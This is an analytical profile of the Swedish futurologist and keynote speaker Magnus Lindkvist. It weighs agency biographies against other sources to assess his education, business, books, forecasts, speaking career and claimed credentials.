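# Magnus Lindkvist: Swedish trendspotter, futurologist and keynote speaker

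## How did Magnus Lindkvist become a trendspotter?

Magnus Lindkvist is a Swedish author and conference speaker who has worked as a trendspotter and futurologist since the early 2000s. A trendspotter looks for changes in how people behave and think, and explains them, usually to businesses. A futurologist studies and speaks about possible futures. Neither title is legally protected or requires a qualification, so very different people use them. *The Future Landscape* (Andersson, 2008), a working paper from the Swedish Institute for Futures Studies, describes a spectrum of institutions in this field. Some claim independent expertise and scientific certainty about the future, while others try to build knowledge of it through participation and public debate. Lindkvist works on the commercial side of the field, where companies pay for insight and often want to be entertained as well.

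His main product is the keynote, the main speech at a conference. Organisers often hire an outsider to give it, usually through a speakers' bureau, an agency that markets speakers and takes their bookings. *Magnus Lindkvist*, by Thinking Heads, describes the booking process. The client sends the bureau the event's goals and a budget, and the bureau replies within 24 hours. It then checks whether Lindkvist is free, negotiates the fee and arranges a call between the two sides, before handling the contract and logistics. The process takes between two weeks and two months.

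Bureaus like this one also publish most of the biographies of Lindkvist, so those biographies are advertisements as well as sources. The bureaus copy text, too. London Speaker Bureau's *Magnus Lindkvist* and Inspiring Speaker's *Magnus Lindkvist* both credit him with "the thirst of an unrelieved rock star", a phrase that two writers are unlikely to have come up with separately. So when several bureaus agree about his past, they may well be relying on a single source, quite possibly Lindkvist himself.

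### Business school, film school and a magazine subscription

Lindkvist's master's in business and economics from the Stockholm School of Economics is undisputed, but sources differ on whether he also earned a film degree at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). London Speaker Bureau calls him a graduate of UCLA's film school. His Swedish agency, SpeakersNet, lists "a degree in film production" in *Magnus Lindkvist*, and Speakers Academy lists "a degree in film" in *Magnus Lindkvist MSc*. Copenhagen TV Festival's undated speaker biography, *Magnus Lindkvist*, says only that he "studied film production at UCLA". None of these biographies gives a year or names the programme. The festival's wording is safer to repeat because it is true whether or not he completed a degree.

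Lindkvist's time in Los Angeles did not lead to a film career. *Seeing The Future*, the journalist Bowman's profile of him for a market research magazine, describes a business graduate disillusioned with the film industry he had hoped to join. Schlangenotto (2022), in *Magnus Lindkvist*, an article for another speakers' agency, reports that he tried writing and making films and that neither worked out. "Failure brought me to my passion", he told her. The bureaus describe his film background rather differently. London Speaker Bureau says he fuses the measurable world of business with "the imaginative storytelling of Hollywood", and *Magnus Lindkvist*, a page by the Slovak agency SPEAKERS, calls him a filmmaker by background. His own account of failing at film is more believable because it is less flattering to him.

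In 2001 Lindkvist subscribed to the management magazine *Harvard Business Review*. He told Bowman that it was a whim and that he "certainly couldn't afford it". He wanted to talk about what he was reading, so he began to invite people round for what he called, "rather pretentiously" by his own admission, "intellectual Mondays", with beer, sandwiches and a discussion of some weighty subject. The group grew. Lindkvist was struck by how badly people wanted some idea of what the future might look like, and he decided to make a living from that demand.

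Lindkvist told this founding story about ten years later, and no guest from those Mondays seems to have published an account of them. Still, there is little reason to doubt it, because it is modest and fits what he did afterwards, which was to read other people's ideas and perform them for an audience. He still described the job in nearly those terms in *An interview with the futurologist, trend-spotting phenomenon and DJ OF IDEAS* (Faraguna, 2024), saying that he seldom invents anything and works more like a DJ, sampling ideas and making new stories out of them.

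### Two brand agencies and a job title

Before he worked for himself, he also had jobs at two agencies that advise companies on their brands, according to London Speaker Bureau. He was a brand strategist at Differ, and a planner and account director at Grow, where he sat in the management group. A planner studies customers and works out what a brand should mean to them, while an account director looks after the client. The bureau gives no dates for these jobs. Kruger Cowne, another speaker agency, adds a career in management consulting but doesn't name a firm.

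These jobs get only a line or two in the biographies, but they probably explain more about him than the film school does. Brand strategy involves watching how consumers behave and then persuading executives that it matters. Lindkvist evidently wanted to do the persuading. He later complained to Bowman that market researchers are good at watching but poor at persuading. He compared them to songwriters who need the right singer, and he thought they buried their findings in numbers and technical language to prove they were rigorous.

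Lindkvist told Faraguna that he began calling himself a futurist in the early 2000s because the idea of the future interested him. Then somebody pointed out that the futurists were Italian poets of the 1920s with fascist leanings. Being "neither a fascist nor a dead Italian", he looked for another word. A man at British Telecom, whom he did not name, had the title of futurologist, and Lindkvist chose that as the closest fit. He said these labels came to him "by chance, by accident, by failure" and had sustained his speaking career for twenty years.

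So the word that appears on conference programmes around the world marks no training and no school of thought. He borrowed it from a stranger's job title to avoid a misunderstanding. He is a little more careful with "trendspotter". Faraguna had introduced him as a trendsetter, and he corrected her: a trendsetter has to be "really good and cool", while a trendspotter takes an interest in what other people find interesting. (Inspiring Speaker makes the same slip and has his company employing "top trendsetters".)

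### Pattern Recognition

Lindkvist's company, Pattern Recognition, sold advice about trends. London Speaker Bureau says it helped companies "make sense (and money) out of the future", and Kruger Cowne says he saw a gap in the market for this kind of insight. Neither description makes clear what clients received for the fee. Bowman's profile gives a better idea, because in it Lindkvist laid out what he thought companies should do. He wanted them to treat strategy as a continuous process instead of saving it for an annual meeting. They should track trends in real time if possible, and otherwise every month or two, and decide whether to try each one on a small scale, go into business seriously or leave it alone. Most companies, he said, did none of this and left such questions for a strategy meeting once every five years.

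Bowman put the staff at 15 people in Stockholm, among them quantitative analysts and behavioural scientists. Her profile is undated, but Lindkvist was then writing his third book, published in 2013, so the figure dates from the years just before that. It has no second source. The filed accounts that exist for his business come from a decade later, when it was little more than Lindkvist himself. His limited company, Magnus Lindkvist AB (2024), reported an average of two employees in 2022 and one in 2023. The earlier figure could still be right, since the consultancy may have shrunk in the meantime or the 15 may have included freelancers.

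Sources differ on when Lindkvist founded his company. The agencies give 2005, but Lindkvist told Faraguna that he was building it "from 2003 to 2014". The accounts of Magnus Lindkvist AB give 2005 as its year of registration and describe its business as consulting in marketing, management and trend monitoring. They don't include the name Pattern Recognition, which may have been a trading name for this company or a separate firm; SpeakersNet says he has founded and run several. Gartner's conference listing, *Magnus Lindkvist*, describes him as "Futurologist, Magnus Lindkvist AB", which at least links the speaker to the accounts. Both dates are probably right, with Lindkvist starting this sort of work around 2003, perhaps alongside a job, and registering a company for it two years later.

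The sources have a smaller disagreement about where he works. Inspiring Speaker places him in Zürich, while Speakers Academy places him in Stockholm. The Zürich biography is old, since it credits him with three books, the latest from 2013. It may describe a stay in Switzerland or be wrong. Bowman placed the company in Stockholm, and its registered seat is in Stockholm County.

### The course of 2008

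In the autumn of 2008, a year before his first book, Lindkvist ran a university course called "Trendspotting and Future Thinking" at the Stockholm School of Entrepreneurship, which offers joint courses from several of the city's universities. Nearly every biography of him mentions the course, almost always as "the world's first academically accredited course" in its subject. That phrase contains two claims, that the course was academically accredited and that it was the first of its kind, and one is better supported than the other.

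KTH's *Trendspotting & Future Thinking* (2008), the official syllabus from Stockholm's technical university, confirms that the course was accredited at master's level for 7.5 credits, an eighth of a year's full-time study. Students needed two years of university study, preferably in design, technology, economics or medicine. They met twice a week for seven weeks, and each two-hour session covered a different tool, such as scenario planning, blogs, interviews and focus groups, or "coolhunting", the search for new fashions among the people who start them. They read Malcolm Gladwell's *The Tipping Point* and a short history of thinking about the future, and their grade depended entirely on one project.

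The "world's first" claim has no such support. The phrase appears neither in the KTH syllabus nor on the Stockholm School of Entrepreneurship's current page, *Trendspotting and Future Thinking*, where one would expect the school to mention it. Proving the claim would take a survey of what universities elsewhere taught before 2008, and none of the agencies cites one. *Framsynt fashionista eller trovärdig trendspanare* (Fredriksson, 2008), a conference paper from Lund University, discussed trend analysis as a skill for students to learn in the same year the Stockholm course began, though this doesn't prove that an earlier course existed. The agencies' claim also depends heavily on the exact pairing of "trendspotting" with "future thinking", and almost any course could be called the first of its kind if its title were narrow enough.

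The syllabus doesn't list a teacher, but *How to capitalise on recession* (2008), a blog that a student kept for the course, independently identifies Lindkvist as course director. The student's notes from the lecture of 4 September are the earliest detailed record of how he, or at least his course, explained the profession. The notes define a trend as a description of a change over a short or long time, and the future as a story about where we think, hope or believe we are heading. They describe the trendspotter's role as "to tell persuasive stories about the present and the future to influence others", and add that forecasters, politicians and stock analysts do this too.

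This definition is surprisingly candid for a class that earns students credits. By this standard, a trendspotter succeeds when the audience changes what it does, and can succeed even if the forecast turns out wrong. Other parts of the course were closer to ordinary research. Two weeks later, the same student heard a lecture on ethnography, the method of watching what people do instead of asking them. The lecturer's example was a study of women who said they watched news and documentaries on television but spent most of their viewing time on soaps.

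Lindkvist directed a course at the school that others have since taken over, but SPEAKERS presents this as a standing post, calling him "Director for Trendspotting and Future Thinking". Stockholm School of Entrepreneurship's *Trend Spotting and Future Thinking*, a later syllabus written with "a pandemic in full force", names Bettina Schwalm as director and Fernanda Torre as co-director. The course ran again from January to March 2026 at Konstfack, Stockholm's university of arts, crafts and design, with course codes at five institutions. KTH's *Trendspotting and Future Thinking* lists the next round as starting on 12 January 2027. The four learning goals of 2008 remain almost word for word. Lindkvist mostly gives speeches, so the course may be the most durable thing he has made outside his books.

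### The police academy and the return

Lindkvist says he built his company in the years up to 2014. He told Faraguna that everything collapsed when the pandemic came. Conferences stopped, which left him with little to sell as a keynote speaker. He left the profession and enrolled at the police academy, but later quit the academy and went back to speaking. He described both decisions as brave, though the second "maybe less so".

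He gave no dates, and SpeakersNet's long biography doesn't mention the episode, so the length of the absence is uncertain. It cannot have been a complete break from public work, because according to SpeakersNet he started a podcast with the music journalist Jan Gradvall in 2020 and published a book with him in 2021. By June 2022, when Schlangenotto wrote about him, he was calling himself a "Disrupted Futurologist" and an agency was promoting his talks again. The accounts of Magnus Lindkvist AB fit that timing, with sales flat from 2020 to 2021 and up by more than half in 2022.

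In November 2024 he told Faraguna that he was rebuilding the company and enjoying it more than the first time, but Magnus Lindkvist AB (2026) reported that its operations had stopped during 2025. He has presumably moved the work to another company rather than retired, since SpeakersNet is advertising a new keynote of his for 2027.

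## What do his books say about trends and the future?

Lindkvist published at least nine books between 2009 and 2024. The early ones are about noticing change. In the books that follow, he expresses a good deal of doubt about forecasting, and the later ones are mostly about causing change. They are popular business books, and most are short. His books for LID Publishing, his main publisher since 2013, are usually 128 to 168 pages long.

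The first book, *Everything We Know Is Wrong*, has 256 pages and contains most of what he says about trends as such. Celebrity Speakers, one of his agencies, dates it to 2009. Marshall Cavendish published it in English, including a Singapore edition in March 2011. The Swedish title is reportedly *Trendspanarens handbok* ("the trendspotter's handbook"), and some English editions use the translation as their subtitle.

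### Why people miss change

Adults tend to believe that the world is still as it was when they grew up, and that whatever is happening now is an exception. Lindkvist, in *Everything We Know Is Wrong*, asks why, and offers seven insights into how the mind notices change or fails to. The start-up blog Young Upstarts went through them in its 2011 review of the book, where the reviewer promised seven and listed six. (The publisher advertises seven as well, without naming them.)

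People can miss a change because it is too slow, because it is too sudden, or because it consists of pieces so small that they see each one but not the whole. Lindkvist told Bowman that slow change alters life by "a percent of a percent every day", and that after 20, 30 or 50 years everything will be drastically different. He probably meant this as a figure of speech, but the arithmetic works. Something that grows by an imperceptible 0.01% a day doubles in 19 years and reaches about six times its original size in 50.

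The other reasons lie with the observer. People think linearly, so they expect a quantity to grow by the same amount each year when it may be growing by the same percentage. If something starts at 1 and doubles every year, a linear thinker who has watched it go from 1 to 2 expects it to reach 11 after ten years, but it reaches 1,024. SPEAKERS describes this mismatch between linear brains and "exponential times" as the basis of his talks. "Present-ism" is the simpler belief that tomorrow will be more or less like today. Pessimists are so sure that everything is getting worse that they overlook improvements.

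These habits are real. Psychologists have shown since the 1970s that people underestimate exponential growth, and the Swedish physician Hans Rosling described several of the same tendencies in *Factfulness* (2018), including overlooking slow change. But as an explanation, the list covers too much. It includes one reason for missing slow changes and another for missing sudden ones, so almost any surprise fits it. The publisher's description gives the recession that followed the 2008 crash as an example of an invisible trend. People could have missed that crash because debts had built up gradually or because banks collapsed suddenly, and the list supports either explanation. Having both gives a reader little help in deciding where to look next time, so the list works better as a set of questions to ask oneself.

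The book's title makes a larger claim. Lindkvist told Bowman that science "kills off knowledge" about matters such as the shape of the earth and the causes of illness. He said futurology should do the same by asking what people base their assumptions on. That is a good question to put to a board of directors, but the title, taken literally, would also discredit the seven insights.

The reviewer at Young Upstarts liked that the book challenges assumptions and ends each chapter with a "trendspotting manual" of action points. But it contained so many Malcolm Gladwell-style observations that the reviewer sometimes found the ideas hard to connect and wanted "some hefty editing". That complaint is serious for a handbook, because readers have to be able to repeat the method on their own. The reviewer also criticized the illustrations and the garish cover.

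### A walk down a city street

Lindkvist also sorts trends into four classes, mainly by how long they last. He explained them to Bowman by describing a walk through a city. On the pavement, one sees microtrends in what people are wearing and talking about, what is in their shopping bags and what they are going home to watch. These fads last about five years at most. From a step back, one can see from the shopfronts which shops have closed and which are doing well. These are signs of macrotrends, which last seven to ten years.

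Lindkvist sees megatrends, which are changes in society as a whole, when he looks at the city from further away. They show in its new buildings and student housing, its mosques, and the churches that have become discos. Gigatrends, his word for very long shifts in how people live and work, are not visible from any distance. They involve things most people take for granted, such as the relations between men and women or ideas about marriage.

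He tells companies that an insight into a microtrend might produce the next Crocs sandal or the hit phone of the year, but that lasting success depends on the two slowest classes of trend. His example is IKEA, which he says succeeds because the middle class has grown worldwide. He thinks people who read a lot of news get the opposite impression because newspapers are full of stories about volcanic ash and terrorism.

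The walk is easy to remember and changes how one looks at a street. It is harder to use for forecasting, since nobody knows how long a trend will last until it is over. Crocs, for example, came on the market in 2002 and are still selling, far beyond the five years he allows for a fad. In the IKEA example, the growing middle class does not by itself explain the company's success, because plenty of other furniture companies had the same market and did not do as well. Some of the vocabulary is also borrowed, and Lindkvist himself says he samples ideas. The American writer John Naisbitt had already popularized "megatrend" with a 1982 bestseller.

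When Bowman asked which gigatrends companies should be watching, Lindkvist named the rise of entrepreneurship, narrower specialisation and automation. More people working for themselves would unsettle taxes and health insurance, which depend on the idea of employment. As an example of specialisation, he said that aircraft mechanics could once handle several kinds of plane and now work on a single model. He told young people to assume that their dream job did not exist yet. These trends are sensible ones to watch, but he attached no numbers or dates to them, so his predictions are nearly impossible to disprove.

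### What counts as a trend

Lindkvist has changed what he means by "trend", or at least how he presents it. In his 2008 course, almost any change over time counted as a trend. He described trendspotting to Bowman as "a pretty rigorous discipline" that tracks behaviour over long periods, using evidence that includes economic statistics.

By 2022 he was saying that a trend should be new and provocative, a "small, combustible part of a packaged revolution". He told Schlangenotto that "trend" originally meant a turning point, so a trendspotter should look for anomalies and exceptions. (The etymology is roughly right: the Old English verb *trendan* meant to turn or roll.) He complained that people usually misuse the word to repeat conventional wisdom about climate change, globalisation or healthy eating.

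By that standard, his own gigatrends are hardly trends. The growth of the middle class is neither new nor combustible, and globalisation, which he dismissed as a cliché, is the kind of slow shift he had told companies to build on. The two definitions suit his work as both a consultant, who needs changes that last long enough to plan for, and a keynote speaker, who needs something the audience hasn't heard before.

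The word "packaged" also implies that someone does the packaging. *On Trend*, a scholarly book about the trend business (Powers, 2019), describes professionals who explain, predict and sometimes manufacture trends. Lindkvist gave Faraguna a mild example. In early 2009 he began to talk about "infobesity", the idea that people are well informed but have brains full of junk food. People often credited him with inventing the term, though he hadn't. He believed that it became word of the year in 2010, but didn't say who had chosen it.

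Lindkvist's advice for finding trends is to go where others don't, "talk to the crazy people" and avoid Google and the newsstand. This may well turn up ideas that competitors have missed, but finding out how common those ideas are requires statistics, which he used to praise.

### Can anyone predict the future?

His next two books deal with what people can't see coming. *The Attack of the Unexpected* draws on studies of and interviews with people whose lives an unexpected event has changed. It aims to help readers use uncertainty instead of fearing it, according to Celebrity Speakers' *Magnus Lindkvist Publications*. The agency dates the book to 2011 there and to 2010 in another list. Its examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001, the credit crunch and the rise of the World Wide Web. The web is an odd example, because it grew in public for years and was unexpected only to people with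 the blind spots that Lindkvist had described in his first book.

*When the Future Begins* (Lindkvist, 2013) applies long-term thinking to ordinary decisions such as pensions, marriage and the choice of a school. Lindkvist argues that people plan poorly because nobody has given them the tools. He expresses scepticism about his own trade in two of the seven chapter titles, "The fine art and questionable science of predicting the future" and "Futurological fallacies and predictive pitfalls". The economist Tim Harford endorsed the book as a concise guide that would make readers think and act differently. *The Future Book* (2015) offers 50 ways to "future-proof" work and life.

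In 2022 Lindkvist told Schlangenotto that humans cannot predict the future. According to Premium Speakers, his starting point is that nothing is shaped more by the present than prophecies about the future. The announcement of a 2017 lecture at Chalmers, a technical university in Gothenburg, jokes that people predicted flying cars and got "Gangnam Style", Brexit and Donald Trump. In a more recent talk listed by Gartner, he tells leaders to "prototype futures instead of predicting them".

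Yet when Bowman asked how a business could prepare for the unexpected, Lindkvist replied, "We can predict." He said the business cycle will cause companies severe trouble every five or seven years, from a fairly mild recession to a depression.

The two positions are compatible up to a point, because one can expect recessions without being able to date the next one. But "every five or seven years" sounds like a timetable, and recessions have not kept to it. He gave the interview around 2011 or 2012. The euro area had gone back into recession in 2011, barely two years after the previous one ended. The next recession in the United States began in February 2020, more than ten years after the last, and was caused by a pandemic. An American company that had prepared for one in 2015 would have been about five years early.

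His figure works much better as an average. American recessions since 1945 have begun about six years apart, though individual gaps have ranged from a year and a half to twelve years. His practical advice depends only on the average. He said companies can't imagine a slump during a boom, or a boom during a slump, so they should judge a good quarter against the past ten years. That advice would have been useful in 2019, even though nobody could have predicted the pandemic recession that began the next year.

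### The fear of running out of oil

One of his forecasts is specific enough to check. According to an undated SPEAKERS page that seems to be from around 2010, he expected that people would look back on the fear of "peak oil" as a curious example of turn-of-the-century pessimism, and that the next generation would have cheaper and more efficient energy.

Peak oil is the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum and begins to decline. Cooper wrote in *Peak Experience* (2006) that experts disagreed over whether the decline had already begun or would begin within thirty years. *Brown dystopia or green hope* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2013) recounts a June 2010 debate in which Kjell Aleklett, a professor at Uppsala in Sweden, predicted a peak within about 20 years and argued that the gloomiest climate forecasts were therefore exaggerated.

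Lindkvist was largely right about the fear of peak oil. By December 2015 oil cost about $50 a barrel, and Häggblom (2015), in *The Peak Oil Preacher*, conceded that peak oil was easy to dismiss as a myth, even though the author she interviewed still believed in it. The question has since shifted to demand. In an interview, Techlife News asked the energy analyst Jarand Rystad when oil consumption would peak.

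He was less right about the reason. His example of a solution was a genome scientist who used bacteria to make diesel, but the new oil came mostly from fracking, which releases oil from rock that ordinary wells can't exploit. Aleklett went to Texas to study the fracking industry and returned more convinced than ever that he was right, according to Elektor Magazine's *Kjell Aleklett*, an interview from about 2014. His 20 years run until about 2030, so he could still prove right. The promise of cheaper energy has a mixed record. Oil prices were low in 2015, but gas and electricity prices in Europe reached record highs in 2022.

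Even so, this was a good call, and it follows from the first book. The peak oil writers were pessimists, and they underestimated new ways of getting oil out of the ground. But being suspicious of pessimism doesn't help anyone distinguish a false alarm from a true one. Stockholm Resilience Centre introduced the same 2010 debate with a warning that burning the remaining fossil fuels could bring catastrophic climate change. Someone who dismissed both worries as the mood of the time would have been right about peak oil but badly wrong about climate change.

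### From spotting change to making it

Lindkvist's later books broadly suggest making something new and seeing what happens, as an alternative to unreliable forecasts. In *Minifesto* (LID, 2016), he objects to grand narratives of crisis and decline, and complains that thinking about the future often amounts to having opinions about other people's opinions. He recommends collecting strange and conflicting small ideas, because he believes the world changes when a single person does something new. His objection to grand narratives is hard to reconcile with his gigatrends, which are grand narratives themselves.

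*Creative Friction* (2021), his book with Gradvall, examines what creative people have in common through the history of popular culture. Lindkvist gives an example in an article of the same title for a Finnish business festival. (The festival credits the text to *Minifesto*, but the last lines are about 2022, so he must have revised it.) He borrows the musician Brian Eno's word "scenius" for the creative intelligence of a group. He argues that the members should be neither so alike that the group becomes a sect nor so different that they are in constant conflict.

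His example is Depeche Mode, who were recording in rural Denmark in the late 1980s. Martin Gore brought a demo of a slow ballad, "Enjoy the Silence", and Alan Wilder suggested turning it into a disco song. Gore hated the idea. When asked for a melody, he hammered out the most irritating sound he could find on a keyboard. Wilder heard a tune in it. Gore refused to play it on a guitar at first, but Wilder persuaded him. The song became the band's most successful single to that point. Wilder made one more album with them and then left, feeling betrayed.

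Lindkvist tells this story well and includes the unhappy ending, which many business authors would have cut. But it is weak evidence, because the members were also very talented and many other bands have quarrelled in studios and produced nothing. He offers no way to tell the right amount of friction from too much, except by whether the song becomes a hit.

The next two books, both published by LID, apply the idea to setbacks and to individuals. In *The Reset Book* (2023), Lindkvist calls the situation after a crisis "Year Zero" and argues that people and companies can come back bigger, better or at least different. In *The Dare to be Different Book* (2024), he distinguishes competing, or being better than others, from creating, or bringing new ideas into the world. Jaico Books, which published the Indian edition in 2025, adds that technology and social pressure are smoothing out people's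 quirks. Celebrity Speakers also lists *The Business of Speaking* (2024), evidently about his own trade.

He made the argument more bluntly to Faraguna. He avoids the word "creativity" because it makes him think of workshops with sticky notes, where the ideas are bad because they are safe. He said creation takes courage and "tends to be a very bad idea in the short run", so society should protect and reward creators, especially when they fail. His example was Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who told colleagues to wash their hands and died in an asylum. People still know Semmelweis's name because he was right. Most doctors whose colleagues rejected their ideas were presumably wrong, and the example doesn't show how to tell in advance which ones are right.

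### Cheap failures and expensive coffee

Lindkvist's answer to that problem is to run frequent, inexpensive experiments. A company that puts a lot of money into one idea and fails suffers "pain and punishment", he told Bowman, and becomes less willing to try again. Nobody can tell beforehand whether an odd idea is bad or just early. Nokia moved into touch-screen phones in 2004 and found no ready market, but the iPhone found one a few years later. The makers of the game *Angry Birds* had released 51 games before it, with little international success. Lindkvist still holds this view, and his featured talk for 2027 is titled "Be Wrong Cheaply".

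This is probably the most useful idea in his work, because it doesn't require anyone to be good at forecasting. But his favourite illustration of patience, the coffee brand Nespresso, doesn't support it very well, and he has told the story in two ways. In Bowman's interview, Nespresso sold at a loss for 15 years until demand for good coffee at home coincided with a fashion for kitchen gadgets. In Schlangenotto's article, the company started in 1986 and broke through only when George Clooney began to promote it in 2009.

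Neither version fits the history. Silberzahn (2010), who uses the same case to teach innovation, writes in *Nespresso* that Nestlé licensed the technology in 1974 and first made a profit in 1995. That was 21 years after the licence and nine years after the 1986 start, so the figure of 15 matches neither. The Clooney version is further off. Nespresso was already the fastest-growing brand inside Nestlé by the mid-2000s, according to Faster Than Normal's *Four Hundred Per Second*, and Clooney's first advertisements for it date from 2006.

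Lindkvist's broad point that new products can take decades still holds, but each version of the story supports a different lesson. In his first version, the company holds on until the market is ready, and in his second, it finds a film star. Silberzahn describes repeated technical problems, failed launches and attempts to sell to the wrong markets with the wrong business models, which suggests that Nestlé succeeded by changing its approach. The process was also expensive. Nestlé is the world's largest food company and could afford to be wrong for 21 years, but few of the companies that hire Lindkvist could.

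## Where does he speak, and how well documented is his reputation?

Lindkvist told Faraguna that his talks normally last 45 minutes, and that he had to prepare new material when an academy asked for two 90-minute sessions. He also said, adapting a joke he attributed to the comedian Kevin Hart, that he makes his money when he reads and writes, and only collects it on stage.

Celebrity Speakers describes the performance as a mix of images, video, sound and the spoken word. SPEAKERS adds that he often begins with a cartoon or ends by playing the ukulele. Lindkvist calls his method "intellectual acupuncture". According to Content, another Swedish agency, the needles are insights, examples and observations, and he likes to say that they work through "Ahhh", "Haha" and "A-ha!"

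CreativeMornings, a series of morning lectures for people in creative jobs, published an undated summary of a talk he gave in Stockholm. He told the audience that some ideas are transitional, meaning they spread around the world and grow, while others are transformational and make "magic" happen. He put technology in the second group. He said journeys used to take weeks, and now "everything, even 20 elephants, can be transported within 22 hours".

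The elephants make a dull fact about freight hard to forget, but they do little to support his theory, because faster transport mostly helps existing things spread, which he had just called transitional. His distinction resembles one that the investor Peter Thiel draws in *Zero to One* (2014), between copying what works and making something new. Lindkvist named Thiel as an inspiration to Faraguna, so he may have borrowed this idea too.

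Organisers often want him to speak when the audience is tired. SpeakersNet quotes Frank Dillon, a journalist at an Irish business magazine, calling him a "sure-fire graveyard shift winner". In *Magnus Lindkvist testimonials*, a page of client praise, the organiser of a 2014 media conference in Vienna recalls that he spoke last, to 150 senior executives who had spent the day hearing about Google and Netflix. Danish AM Hub, which promotes 3D printing, told Speaker Agency it had booked him as an "energizer" for its 2021 summit.

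Many clients enjoy his talks. Allianz Global Assistance, an insurer, reports that participants at its management meeting in Chamonix gave him a score of 97.8%. But agencies choose which comments to publish, and these are mostly about the mood in the room. The most practical result that SpeakersNet quotes comes from a client who said Lindkvist's online session helped set the focus for the rest of the day's discussions. His own course taught that trendspotters tell stories to influence people, but an audience's enjoyment is weak evidence that a talk influenced them.

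### What he costs and whom he has to please

Speakers Corner, a London agency, advertises Lindkvist at £10,000 to £15,000, and JLA, another British agency, lists him at £10,000 to £25,000. These ranges help clients budget but don't show what anyone has paid.

*Inspiratörer peppar företagen* (2011), an article in SvD Näringsliv, the business section of the daily *Svenska Dagbladet*, reported that speaking fees in Sweden ranged from 5,000 kronor to 150,000 (about £14,000 at the time) for a celebrity such as the television cook Per Morberg. Fredrik Sjöholm, who was in charge of speakers at the Swedish bureau Talarforum, told the paper that fame didn't guarantee bookings. He said the speakers most in demand were hardly known to the public, and their reputations spread by word of mouth. He gave Lindkvist as an example and said Lindkvist's secret was tailoring each talk to the listeners' industry.

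Lindkvist's talks may be less tailored than they seem. Danish AM Hub said the talk seemed made for its event, although he had probably given it several times before. Repeating a talk is only a minor fault, but a client paying for tailoring might want to ask how much of it is new.

Lindkvist told Faraguna that at his prices a talk "has to be very good", and compared himself to a restaurant with three Michelin stars. He also compared speaking to flying a plane, because a speaker has to keep going even if the engine stops. In his line of work, he said, "the customer is always right even when they are wrong". One Danish client hated what he did and sent him a very long email the next day. It bothered him for a year, and it didn't help when friends suggested that he had been too good for the Danes.

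He added that he lacked the strength to "speak truth to power" and wasn't brave enough to make enemies. This is an awkward admission for someone whose agencies market him as a provocateur. An older Speakers Corner page advertises "politically incorrect humour", and he told the CreativeMornings audience that the future should be "dangerous" and "difficult". But a speaker who relies on recommendations can only be provocative up to a point. JLA's description is probably more accurate. It says that he overturns assumptions and paints a "reassuring picture" of people adapting to change. The organiser in Vienna was likewise pleased to learn that one could think about the future without an anxiety attack.

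### Accountants, students and television people

Kruger Cowne says Lindkvist has spoken to Goldman Sachs, MTV, the BBC, Coca-Cola and McDonald's, but gives no dates or events. The list is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because companies rarely publish the programmes of their internal meetings.

His public conference appearances are better documented. In 2014 he gave a keynote at Future of Consumer Intelligence, a market research conference, and the organisers interviewed him for Informa Connect's *Speaker Spotlight* (2014). According to a thank-you letter reproduced by NMP Live, another agency, the accountancy body ACCA took him to Hong Kong, Singapore, Shanghai, Kuala Lumpur and Beijing that May, and his energy lasted until the final city despite a "gruelling travel schedule".

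On 8 February 2017, Lindkvist lectured in the students' union building at Chalmers in connection with the careers fair CHARM. The talk had the same title as his 2013 book, *When the Future Begins*, and the announcement applied it to students' dreams "in jobs, life and love". Nordic Business Forum's recorded interview with him, *Future trends, business, and leadership with Magnus Lindkvist*, is dated 24 January 2019. He spoke at the Stockholm conference Brilliant Minds in 2022.

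More recently, the research and advisory company Gartner has booked him for at least two conferences, though its listings give no dates. The listing for an American sales leaders' conference describes a keynote on "Futurecraft" inspired by his 2025 book on AI, so it is probably not much older than the book. The listing for a British finance conference describes a talk about how people build the future in small everyday moments. The Copenhagen TV Festival lists him as a speaker for 2026.

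Accountants, engineering students, finance directors and television producers share little professional knowledge, so a general talk about the future is one of the few things an agency could sell to all of them.

### A podcast that went quiet

In 2020 Lindkvist and Jan Gradvall, his co-author on *Creative Friction*, started the Swedish podcast *Gradvall + Magnus*. According to the podcast database Rephonic, it covers the origins of everything from piano concertos and computer games to multinational companies and Nobel Prize discoveries. One episode is about what happens to people in a society without paper, and another is about the observation that what is easy for humans is hard for machines, and vice versa.

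Listeners gave the podcast 4.8 out of 5 across 103 ratings. But Rephonic counts only 32 episodes, about seven months' worth for a podcast it classes as weekly. According to the blurb above the episode list, life has to be incomplete, and "so perhaps does our podcast". In a review from around 2022, a listener asked where the two hosts had gone. SpeakersNet still describes the podcast in the present tense, on the same page that advertises Lindkvist's keynote for 2027.

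His presence in the rest of the Swedish media is harder to trace. The SvD Näringsliv article has no interview with him and mentions him only because a bureau recommended him. Older radio and television appearances may well exist but have left little trace online. Still, SpeakersNet, which calls him one of "Sweden's leading international speakers", quotes an Irish journalist's verdict on him rather than a Swedish one. This fits Sjöholm's description of a speaker whom conference organisers know but the public mostly doesn't.

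### A member of TED

Several agencies connect Lindkvist with TED, the American conference famous for its short talks, but they describe his role differently. London Speaker Bureau calls him a "member" of TED, JLA an "active member", NMP Live an "active contributor" and Kruger Cowne a "regular contributor". A contributor presumably gives talks, while a member might only sit in the audience.

The strongest version, "TED fellow since 2004", is wrong if it refers to TED's official fellowship. TED (2009) announced the Fellows programme as new on 2 February 2009, and TED (2012) confirms that it launched that year. The programme grew out of a 2007 conference in Tanzania where 100 fellows took part, but that was still three years after 2004.

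"Member" is easier to explain, because TED seems to have used the word for people who attended. TED announced in 2012 that the fellows would take part as "full members" of that year's conference. Most likely, Lindkvist began attending TED in 2004 and somebody later mistook a fellow member for a Fellow. Standard admission cost $6,000 in 2009, according to Creative Commons' *New TED Fellows Program* (2009). If he did attend from 2004, he was spending a lot of money on conferences only a few years after he couldn't afford a magazine subscription.

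His TEDx talks are no better documented, and the claim that he gave them rests on agency profiles. Leading Minds, another agency, lists "TED & TEDx" among his topics but names no event, year or title. TEDx events are local conferences that use TED's format under licence, and their organisers normally publish the talks.

### Two prizes and a thousand keynotes

London Speaker Bureau says that Lindkvist won the "coveted" award of Business Speaker of the Year in Sweden in 2009, but it doesn't say who gave the award, and neither do Kruger Cowne and Speakers Corner. Sjöholm told SvD Näringsliv that Lindkvist had won the prize for best speaker from Talarforum, a bureau whose customers vote for the winner. The article gives no year, but this is almost certainly the same prize.

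The award is real, though narrower than "Speaker of the Year in Sweden" sounds. Talarforum earns its money by booking speakers, and a prize helps it sell the winner. But the voters were people who hire speakers and probably knew more about what makes a good conference talk than a jury of celebrities would have.

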